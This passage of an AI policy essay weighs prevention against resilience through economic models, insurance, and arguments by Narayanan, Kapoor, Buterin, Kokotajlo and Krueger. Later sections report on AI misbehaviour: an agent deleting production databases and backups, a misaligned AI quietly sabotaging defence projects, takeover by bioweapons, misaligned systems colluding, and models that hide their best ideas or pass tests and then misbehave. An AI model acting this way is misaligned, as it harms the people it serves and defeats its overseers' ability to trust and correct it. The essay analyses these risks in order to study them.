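3. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and suggest changes.
4. Exercises and real incidents would show which scenarios and plans needed updating.

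For instance, a cloud company might plan to keep a suspicious AI agent running until a regulator orders a shutdown, while the regulator plans to wait for a report from the cloud company. Comparing their plans would reveal before an emergency that each is waiting for the other. The authority could keep sensitive plans confidential, and the registry could start with a few willing organisations in one country.

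Mengesha acknowledges several weak points. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, and companies or officials might influence the choice for their own benefit. Organisations might file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. Even good plans could create false confidence.

Mengesha suggests encouraging useful plans with rewards such as government contracts, access to public computing power or more lenient regulation. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they broke their promises. The bond seems safer than lenient regulation, which could let a developer weaken its upstream safeguards in return for a promise to respond well if those safeguards fail. Mengesha still considers prevention the priority for extinction risks.

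### The moral hazard argument

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone or something else will limit the damage. A driver who feels safe in a seat belt might drive faster and endanger pedestrians. Some people worry that adapting to climate change, or geoengineering such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, could make governments less willing to cut emissions.

For AI, the argument has three premises:

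1. Resilience reduces the harm from an AI failure.
2. Developers, regulators or voters respond by accepting less safety.
3. The extra risk outweighs the benefit of the resilience.

The first premise is plausible for basic defences, such as offline backups, but many other defences have not been tested against AI harms. Even backups can fail if an AI agent can reach them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

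The second premise is harder to assess because a reduction in safety spending isn't always a mistake. In the basic model, a planner should buy less prevention when resilience gets cheaper. The concern is that a developer will relax its safeguards too far because other people bear much of the harm.

But a developer that bears none of the harm has no financial incentive to prevent it, so resilience can't weaken that incentive. Tan (2026) finds something similar in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the model, the winner takes nearly all the benefit, but a catastrophe would harm both competitors equally.

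Suppose the first developer to deploy gets $10 billion, but deployment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each developer $200 billion. A developer that deploys first loses $10 billion on average. If it waits, its rival deploys instead, and it loses $20 billion on average, so it deploys first. If resilience halves the damage, the average losses fall to $0 and $10 billion. Deploying first is still better by $10 billion, so resilience doesn't change the decision.

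Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers decide whether to cooperate before a race begins. Cooperation can last in this model if the harm from a misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Resilience could undermine cooperation by reducing that harm below the advantage. Whether resilience encourages recklessness may therefore depend on whether developers could still agree to avoid a race.

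The third premise fails in Tsoy's model. If resilience halves the cost of each accident to the firms, and doubling safety training halves the accident rate, the equations imply that total training falls by 29%. Accidents become 41% more common, which cancels part of the benefit, but their total cost to the firms still falls by 29%. However, people whom the resilience doesn't protect suffer 41% more harm from accidents.

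Companies can also respond by using more AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. Wider use makes the company more productive but makes break-ins more likely and more damaging. Better containment, such as restricting which data an AI system can reach, reduces the damage from each break-in.

The table uses Choi's equations with invented values for two companies. Containment halves the damage from a break-in for a given amount of AI use.

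| Company | Containment | AI use | Chance of break-in | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains little from AI | Existing | 1.0 | 25% | 4.0 |
| Gains little from AI | Better | 3.3 | 35% | 9.5 |
| Gains a lot from AI | Existing | 17.0 | 25% | 68.0 |
| Gains a lot from AI | Better | 19.3 | 35% | 54.7 |

Fear of break-ins had kept the first company from using much AI. With better containment, it uses more than three times as much, and its expected loss more than doubles. The company is still better off because it becomes much more productive, but its customers may not be if they share the losses from a break-in. The second company was already using AI widely, so its expected loss falls by 20%.

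These models show when moral hazard could outweigh the benefits of resilience, but not how often it does. The climate models don't show this either, because they calculate the best policy rather than measure how governments and voters behave. A useful test for AI would compare organisations that had received help with their defences to similar ones still waiting for it, to see whether the first group started using riskier AI systems.

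If resilience reduces the damage from each failure by 30%, failures would have to become 43% more common to cancel the benefit, and if it reduces the damage by 80%, five times as common. Moral hazard is therefore a stronger objection to defences that help only a little.

### Liability and insurance

Making developers pay for the harm they cause could correct their incentives. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a failure from 20% to 2%. Suppose also that resilience reduces the harm a failure causes from $100 million to $80 million. The table shows whether the developer buys the safeguard if it has to pay for 60% or all of the harm.

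| Harm from a failure ($m) | Developer's share of the harm | Developer's cost without safeguard ($m) | Developer's cost with safeguard ($m) | Keeps safeguard? | Total cost to society ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 12.0 | 11.2 | Yes | 12.0 |
| 80 | 60% | 9.6 | 11.0 | No | 16.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 20.0 | 12.0 | Yes | 12.0 |
| 80 | 100% | 16.0 | 11.6 | Yes | 11.6 |

When the developer pays for only 60% of the harm, resilience leads it to drop the safeguard, and society ends up worse off even if the resilience was free. When the developer pays for all of the harm, it keeps the safeguard and society benefits from both measures. A fully liable developer may still drop some safeguards as resilience improves, but only those no longer worth their cost.

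Full compensation can create a different moral hazard, because a hospital that expects the developer to cover all its losses has less reason to keep backups. Varian shows that when protection depends on the weakest contribution, making one party pay regardless of fault generally doesn't produce the right amount of effort. A negligence rule can work better. Under this rule, a court sets a standard of care for each party, and anyone who falls short pays for the resulting losses. The court could require safeguards from the developer and backups from the hospital, but it would need to know what reasonable care means for a new technology.

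Liability also can't make a company pay more than it has. If a developer with $20 billion causes $100 billion of harm, it loses at most $20 billion. Resilience that halves the harm to $50 billion doesn't reduce that payment, so it doesn't weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harm, though that incentive was already too weak.

For catastrophic risks, Tan finds that a large enough private liability could stop developers from deploying too early. Nobody could collect it after human extinction, but Tan argues that it would still deter developers because they can't tell in advance whether a misaligned AI would cause extinction or a smaller disaster that they would have to pay for. The deterrent works only if developers take the smaller disasters seriously and expect courts to enforce the penalty. Tan also suggests sharing the winner's profits, which would weaken the incentive to deploy first.

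Insurance can extend liability beyond what a company could pay itself, and an insurer that charges according to risk gives the company a reason to be safer. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often test AI models before covering them, which amounts to an outside audit. But the article also quotes an AI insurer saying that the multibillion-dollar cover the largest developers want doesn't exist. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models, which would pay 0.5% of a $10 billion claim.

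Anthropic similarly warned investors in its stock-market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Its insurance also didn't fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Insurers particularly fear one AI failure that harms many customers at once. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error. Many insurers are removing AI cover from general policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* mentions a review that found 2,369 filings for generative AI exclusions across 49 US states by mid-2026. Some cyber insurers instead cover AI failures explicitly, but often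 with low limits. A company with $5 million of cyber cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government policy to support a stronger insurance market that would speed up the adoption of AI. Some people in the industry have also called for a government backstop for the largest liabilities. That could help victims get compensation, but if developers paid nothing for it, or all paid the same amount, taxpayers would subsidise the riskiest ones. Charging each developer according to its safety record would preserve more of the incentive to be safe, although governments would find the risk as hard to estimate as insurers do.

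### Would it be better to fail early?

A more radical argument is that safety measures can be harmful even if nobody becomes careless. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. If AI is certain to fail eventually, safety measures might delay the first serious failure until AI is more powerful and can do more harm.

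Cappelen and colleagues present defenders of AI safety with a puzzle, an argument that people shouldn't make AI safer. The argument assumes that a serious AI failure will happen, and that the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. It also assumes that safety measures raise AI's expected power at that point, and that people shouldn't do things they expect to make the outcome worse.

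The result depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose a failure in year t would do t² units of damage, so a failure in year 10 is 100 times as bad as one in year 1. Suppose also that safety measures cut the chance of a first failure from 20% to 10% a year. The table shows the expected damage from the first failure if the danger ends after a certain time, perhaps because people solve the safety problem or stop building dangerous systems.

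| How long the danger lasts | Without safety measures | With safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 years | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Forever | 45 | 190 |

If the danger lasts forever, a first failure is certain, and the safety measures make that failure about four times as damaging. If the danger lasts five years, the measures reduce the expected damage by 30%. So anyone who dismisses safety measures must also believe that the danger will last a long time or grow very quickly.

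Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough to end the danger, because it depends on fallible people and institutions. Near-perfect safety also gets harder and harder to achieve, while causing damage takes little precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, safety would sometimes fall behind, and the consequences would get worse as AI became more powerful. These are reasons for pessimism, but they don't show that failure is certain.

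Another objection is that the argument leaves out every failure after the first. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, a town and a city. Saving the village saves 2,000 lives, even though the first successful attack is then the larger one on the town. They accept this reasoning when the later attacks will happen regardless. But they reply that with AI, an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one, whereas a good safety record might attract money and speed up dangerous research.

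Resilience could weaken the pressure for safety by making small disasters so easy to survive that nobody learns from them. According to Mengesha, many researchers expect governments to accept strict controls only after a "warning shot". But Tan argues that disasters short of extinction won't stop a race for AGI, because the winner would still take nearly everything. If Tan is right, letting people suffer more in a small disaster would achieve little. Governments can also learn from failures without leaving victims unprotected, for example by investigating near misses and publishing incident reports.

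Cappelen and colleagues are less critical of measures that only limit damage. They don't object to developing antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system is about to spread, unless this encourages faster development of powerful AI. They also argue that such measures could make the timing of failures less predictable, which would raise the expected harm because late failures do much more damage than early ones. In the example above, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while an equal chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average. But they don't explain why better hospitals or backups would make the timing less predictable.

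Their definition of an AI failure, an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, also makes resilience look worse than it is. If better medical care cuts the deaths from an attack from 12,000 to 2,000, the attack no longer counts as a failure. The first failure then comes later, when AI is more powerful, so the medical care appears to have made things worse even though it saved 10,000 lives.

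### When developers pay for resilience

AI developers and their charitable foundations have started to pay for some resilience work. The largest pledge is the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion, only part of which is for AI resilience. From the start, OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* described the pledge as covering life sciences too.

The OpenAI Foundation hasn't published how it will split the $25 billion between the two programmes. Newsday reported after the pledge that the Foundation hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money either. The Foundation later said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, but across four areas that include jobs and community programmes. Even if it spent $1 billion every year on the two areas in the pledge, the money would last 25 years. The roughly $130 million of resilience grants that Zaremba described is about 0.5% of the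 $25 billion.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI announced the pledge. If OpenAI grows, the Foundation will have more to spend on resilience. But a safety rule that reduced the stake's value by 20% would cost the Foundation $26 billion, more than the entire pledge. This is a good reason for other funders to pay for independent research on OpenAI's models, though it doesn't show that the Foundation will favour weak rules.

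The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI itself made a separate commitment of $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support. The programme starts with US organisations such as water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments and community banks. Many of them probably couldn't afford this help otherwise, so the subsidy may go where defences are weakest.

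Much of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products. If OpenAI counts that access at its normal prices, the programme could cost the company less than $1 billion. The programme could also win OpenAI new customers and make many essential services depend on the same AI models. A utility that accepts the offer would still need backups and procedures that work without those models.

Such contributions pay for resilience but give developers little incentive to make their models safer, because the amount doesn't depend on how safe the models are. Governments could instead charge developers a levy that rises with the risk from their models and spend the money on resilience. That would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards, if regulators could measure the risk well enough to set the levy.

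## Which should come first

Most people in this debate would fund some prevention and some resilience. They disagree about which should get money and political effort first, and about what to do when helping one harms the other. For example, publishing a powerful model's weights gives defenders a free tool, but the capability can't be taken back.

### The case for resilience first

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology that people can keep under control, much as they have earlier ones. They want AI policy to centre on resilience, and they reject "nonproliferation", policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on publishing model weights.

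They think such limits can't hold for long. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and malicious developers can ignore licensing rules. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. Even with that bottleneck, nuclear controls have required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. A country that relied mainly on restricting AI would also be badly exposed if a single leak or a cheaper training method defeated the restrictions.

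Kapoor and Narayanan also think society can stop most harm after the output leaves the model. A model would need a lot of personal information to judge its users' intentions reliably, which would create new security risks. Email filters and browsers can block phishing without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Anyone could download the automated tools that have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, but defenders gained more from these tools because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

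Restrictions also burden companies and ordinary users rather than the people who cause the harm. In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit encryption software through export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Finally, resilience doesn't require people to agree about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts ever will, so they favour policies such as early warning systems, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government, which would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own view of AI is wrong. The research organisation RAND (2026), in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, also starts from disagreement among experts and concludes that resilience should be the central goal of public policy. It contrasts this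 with the wait-and-see approach to AI so far, which has done nothing to strengthen institutions.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience on economic grounds. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, and expects "normal AI accidents" to offset part of AI's benefits. The most successful country may be the one that keeps the most after paying for the damage. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion a year to accidents. A more resilient country starts two years later with the same gains but loses only $20 billion a year. Its total net gain catches up eight years after the first country started and is larger from then on.

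Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supports many of the same policies but takes the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, much more seriously. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air, without giving central authorities more power, because an authority strong enough to protect everyone could itself become the danger. Spreading control of defences among many people also avoids relying on the right people, or the right AI, being in charge.

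### The case for prevention first

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks most talk of resilience takes human survival for granted. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026), he expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in about five years unless the world changes course, and thinks extinction could be more likely than not. He calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems because he thinks other measures might lower the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

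The case for prevention doesn't need odds that high. Society learned to defend itself against computer worms by suffering from them first, but it can't learn that way if the first serious mistake leaves no survivors. In the earlier budget model, a large irreversible loss can push most of the budget towards prevention even when the planner thinks the loss is unlikely, as long as prevention works.

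Defences may also arrive too late, which Buterin considers the most compelling criticism of his own position. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, society won't have the decades it needs to build good defences, so it also has to slow the dangerous technology down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause extinction, doubts that people build defences early even when they can. He asks why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of the delusions that other chatbots had encouraged.

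A capable AI system might also undermine the defences. Daniel Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI within a few years and, in one ending, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) argues that AI systems would by then be developing most of the defences. A misaligned system could put a lot of visible effort into defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and its developers might not be able to tell sabotage from an honest difference of judgement. He compares this with murder, where societies rely on catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. His priority is to make sure the most powerful AI systems at any time are trustworthy, since weaker ones matter less.

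Others reach similar conclusions from misuse alone. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI models can gain dangerous abilities that even their developers didn't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling some products. Unexpected abilities are hard to prepare for, because nobody can build a specific defence against a threat they haven't thought of. Kapoor and Narayanan object that Thompson leaves the restrictions vague, but this objection doesn't address his claim that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

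### Is temporary control worth buying?

Both sides accept that control weakens as capabilities spread. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, which is close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills. Better ways of using existing open models can shrink the gap further.

A restriction that lasts only a few months may still be worth its cost. Suppose that each month it prevents $50 million of misuse and blocks $20 million of useful work, for a net gain to society of $30 million. If it costs nothing to set up, even one month is worthwhile. If it costs $90 million to set up, it must last more than three months to be worthwhile.

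Faster diffusion therefore most weakens the case for controls with large one-off costs. A company that already runs a model on its own servers can delay wider access fairly cheaply. A licensing agency costs more to create, but it can spread that cost over many new models, so its value doesn't depend on controlling any one capability for long.

Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They think pre-release evaluations, done well, could give defenders more time, and that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They object more strongly to trying to keep a capability from everyone indefinitely. That would mean restricting open models, then access through APIs, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. They therefore ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, which is a fair question for anyone who proposes to control a capability that already exists.

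Krueger's ban would instead stop the next generation of models from being built, so they couldn't leak. Evidence that open models catch up with closed ones doesn't show that governments couldn't enforce such a ban. But the ban would have to cover every country able to build these models, and that group will grow as training gets cheaper. Buterin warns that whoever cheats most successfully on a slowdown gets ahead, although he counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

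Buterin would begin with legal liability, possibly extended to the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks. This would give companies everywhere a reason to secure their computers. If stronger measures were needed, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them each week, and the approval would apply to every chip or none. He thinks a year of wartime effort on defences could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

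Efficiency gains would weaken this kind of pause too. The cost of training the image classifier mentioned earlier fell about 200-fold in four years. If training became more efficient at that rate during a pause, developers could do the same work with a tenth of the computing power after about 21 months. Some of the 200-fold fall came from cheaper hardware, which wouldn't help under a cap, so a 90% cut might hold them back for somewhat longer. Buterin worries more that armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster, would demand an exemption.

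The erosion of control is a good reason not to rely on restrictions indefinitely, but only a weak argument against a delay that has few downsides and that defenders will use. The delay is worth less when defenders are already overwhelmed, as many open-source maintainers were in 2026.

### Can society absorb a loss of control?

The case for putting prevention first is much weaker if society can recover after people lose control of AI systems. Whether it can recover depends largely on how fast they lose control.

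Bernardi and colleagues describe a slow path to catastrophe in which nobody intends harm. Companies, governments and armed forces hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem cheaper or better. The results become too complicated for people to check, so institutions start using AI auditors. People get worse at making the decisions themselves. If the systems turn out to have the wrong goals, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

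Each step along this path involves a human decision, so society can act at many points. The remedies mentioned earlier, such as limiting automation in high-stakes roles and removing harmful AI systems from them, could slow or reverse the process.

These remedies may not stay available. If a hospital lets an AI system take over its staffing decisions, and a fifth of the managers who used to make them leave each year, only about a third remain after five years and a ninth after ten. Switching the system off would be easy at first but could eventually force the hospital to close. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms become permanent if society leaves them alone even temporarily. Krueger counts this kind of gradual disempowerment as a route to extinction, so society can absorb a slow loss of control only if people act while they still can.

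Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic because they think organisations extend trust in stages. An organisation would take a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly out of service long before giving it control of a factory. They regard deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem and think developers can detect it, partly with the help of AI. The downstream defences that limit misuse would also limit the damage from a misaligned system.

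"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. This is a good argument for research, but it doesn't make the risk small. If astronomers had been unable to measure further, a 2% chance would still have been a reason to prepare.

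The evidence is mixed on whether organisations wait for proof before they trust AI. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which nearly a quarter were making at least moderate use of AI agents but only a fifth had a mature way of governing them. He also lists cases in which agents leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. Some companies do give agents access too early. But people noticed these failures and could learn from them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A system that deliberately hid its aims might not provide such warnings.

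#### The sudden case

In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the leading AI secretly spreads biological weapons through major cities, triggers them all at once and hunts down the survivors with drones. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, finds this outcome implausible because the scenario predicts that AI will cure cancer and ageing by 2029, yet assumes that everyone else's defences stay much as they are today.

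Buterin estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate notice of infection by three, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease that each patient would have passed to 15 other people would then reach fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. Constant genetic monitoring of the air could also reveal a virus designed to spread quietly. These defenses don't guarantee that people would win, but Buterin thinks a good chance that an attack would at least partly fail could deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

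Buterin's argument holds only if the leading AI does not control all the local forces responsible for physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and cannot persuade people that they don't need defences. He expects cybersecurity to favour defenders in the long run, because developers with strong AI tools could find the flaws in their code before releasing it. To guard against persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI systems that check what they read, starting with politicians, officials and others who make the most important decisions.

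Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. His main objection is that nobody would have a trustworthy AI strong enough to prepare the defences. The leading companies might merge or crush their rivals, and any company that took the time to make its AI safe could fall more than three months behind. He fears that even a six-month gap would be too large.

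Tom Davidson, replying to Kokotajlo, thinks defenders could cope with a six-month delay, because an AI planning a takeover would also need years to build factories and other physical infrastructure. The disagreement depends partly on how quickly AI is improving, since faster progress makes the same delay a bigger disadvantage. A system six months behind is about 35% as capable as the leader if capability doubles every four months, but less than 2% as capable if it doubles every month.

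Having several developers helps only if at least one of them builds a trustworthy AI. If five developers each have an independent 30% chance of doing so, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. That falls to 30% if their methods and data are so similar that they all succeed or fail together. Lukas Finnveden adds in the same discussion that several misaligned systems might work together against people and divide the gains. Davidson replies that one of them might instead expose the others in return for a deal with humans, although Finnveden doubts that people would make a credible offer.

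Buterin's defence against a sudden takeover depends on successful prevention, because his protective AI systems have to be trustworthy and only alignment work by their developers can make them so. Alignment and this kind of resilience are therefore complements. But a prevention policy that concentrated advanced AI in one company could remove the rivals the defence also depends on. For this reason, Buterin supports slowing AI down but opposes helping one well-meaning developer win.

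Without a trustworthy AI close behind the leader, society probably couldn't absorb a sudden loss of control, so the planner would budget for it as an irreversible loss.

### The price of restriction and the price of resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience is far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, but they base this on history and principle rather than cost figures. It may be true for AI companies, which pay nothing when a government improves hospital networks. Whether it is true for society as a whole depends on how much useful work the restrictions block and whether the government can build the resilience.

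If an AI model would bring society $12 billion of benefits a year, keeping it from everyone for four months would cost $4 billion. If approved users account for half the benefits and get access immediately, the cost falls to $2 billion. A defence programme that prevents the same harm for $3 billion is better than the full delay but worse than the partial one. The programme may also keep working after the delay would have ended, which counts in its favour.

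If governments finish only half of the defence programmes they pay for, each one that works costs $6 billion, and the full delay looks better. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this weakness. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at all of these. Restricting a few companies is easier because a president can do much of it alone. They would rather repair ordinary policymaking, but a minister who has to act this year may not be able to wait.

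Narayanan and Kapoor also see drawbacks to restricting AI that are hard to measure. When most applications rely on a few approved models, one flaw can affect them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build advanced models, fewer outside researchers can study their safety. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. But people who might die in an AI disaster haven't agreed to that risk either, so consent doesn't clearly favour either side.

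Society would lose much more from a ban on more powerful AI than from a short delay, because it would go without the benefits of every later model for as long as the ban lasted. Krueger would accept that loss because he thinks the alternative may well be extinction. Someone who puts the risk at a tenth of a percent needs a much better estimate of what the ban would achieve before deciding whether to accept it.

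### Preventing extinction while funding the response

Mengesha accepts that prevention matters most for existential risk and that society probably spends too little on it. But even prevention that works 99% of the time will let some failures through, and institutions that can't respond to them have to rely more and more on prevention. He therefore argues that additional effort may do the most good in response and coordination, which are neglected.

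These claims are compatible because the kind of spending that is most valuable overall isn't always the best use of the next million dollars. In the earlier invented example with a $200 million irreversible loss, a planner who buys 15 units of prevention and no resilience cuts the expected loss from $400 million a year to $25 million. Another unit of prevention would save about $1.5 million, while the first unit of resilience would save about $6.2 million.

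Neglect alone doesn't prove that the real world looks like this. Prevention may be neglected too, and some response plans may not work. Mengesha gives good reasons to look for cheap opportunities in response but doesn't estimate what they would achieve. Goemans and colleagues take a similar position on model-level controls. They expect these controls to remain important but think their relative returns may fall as more progress comes from how people use models after training.

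RAND researchers have proposed other combinations for competition between countries. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests that the United States and China combine mutual restraint with resilience, so that neither feels it has to threaten a preventive war. This plan needs China's cooperation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritise avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than race towards advanced AI or restrict its pace. Their strategy gives up the extra time that restraint might provide.

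A government could start with measures that both sides support. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency from AI developers, early warning systems and defences against known risks. Buterin supports transparency and alignment research, and he and Kokotajlo agree that defences will have more time to develop if advanced AI takes longer to arrive. The two sides disagree most about open models and competition. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support both as ways to build resilience, but acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control and want governments to be ready to change course.

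### What would change each side's mind

Some of the disagreement is about facts people can watch for. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting tools that find software flaws would backfire unless the balance shifts from defenders to attackers. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI.

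| Point of disagreement | What should move people towards resilience | What should move people towards prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Can controls last long enough to help? | Open models match restricted ones within weeks, or countries evade a limit on computing power | Controls keep a dangerous capability scarce while defenders fix the worst weaknesses |
| Will defences be ready in time? | Hospitals and utilities install protection before attackers can use a new capability widely | Unfixed flaws keep accumulating and attackers exploit more of them |
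| Will misaligned AI reveal itself early? | Tests catch hidden misbehaviour in low-stakes work, and the corrections last | A system passes its tests and then misbehaves once it has more access |
| Will defenders have a strong AI they can trust? | Several independent developers stay close to the leader with trustworthy systems | One developer pulls far ahead, or every leading model has the same dangerous flaw |
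| Which costs society less? | Governments finish defence projects on time, and restrictions block a lot of useful work | Defence projects stall, and narrow restrictions block little |

Hidden misalignment is the hardest of these to settle by watching how AI systems behave. A deceptive system and a trustworthy one could have the same clean record, so years without trouble would reassure Narayanan and Kapoor much more than Kokotajlo. Davidson suggests a more direct test, in which a developer asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asks human experts to make their own list. An excellent idea that the experts found and the AI left out would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo expects people to explain such gaps away. Developers could find out how well the test works by trying it on a model they had trained to hide its best ideas.
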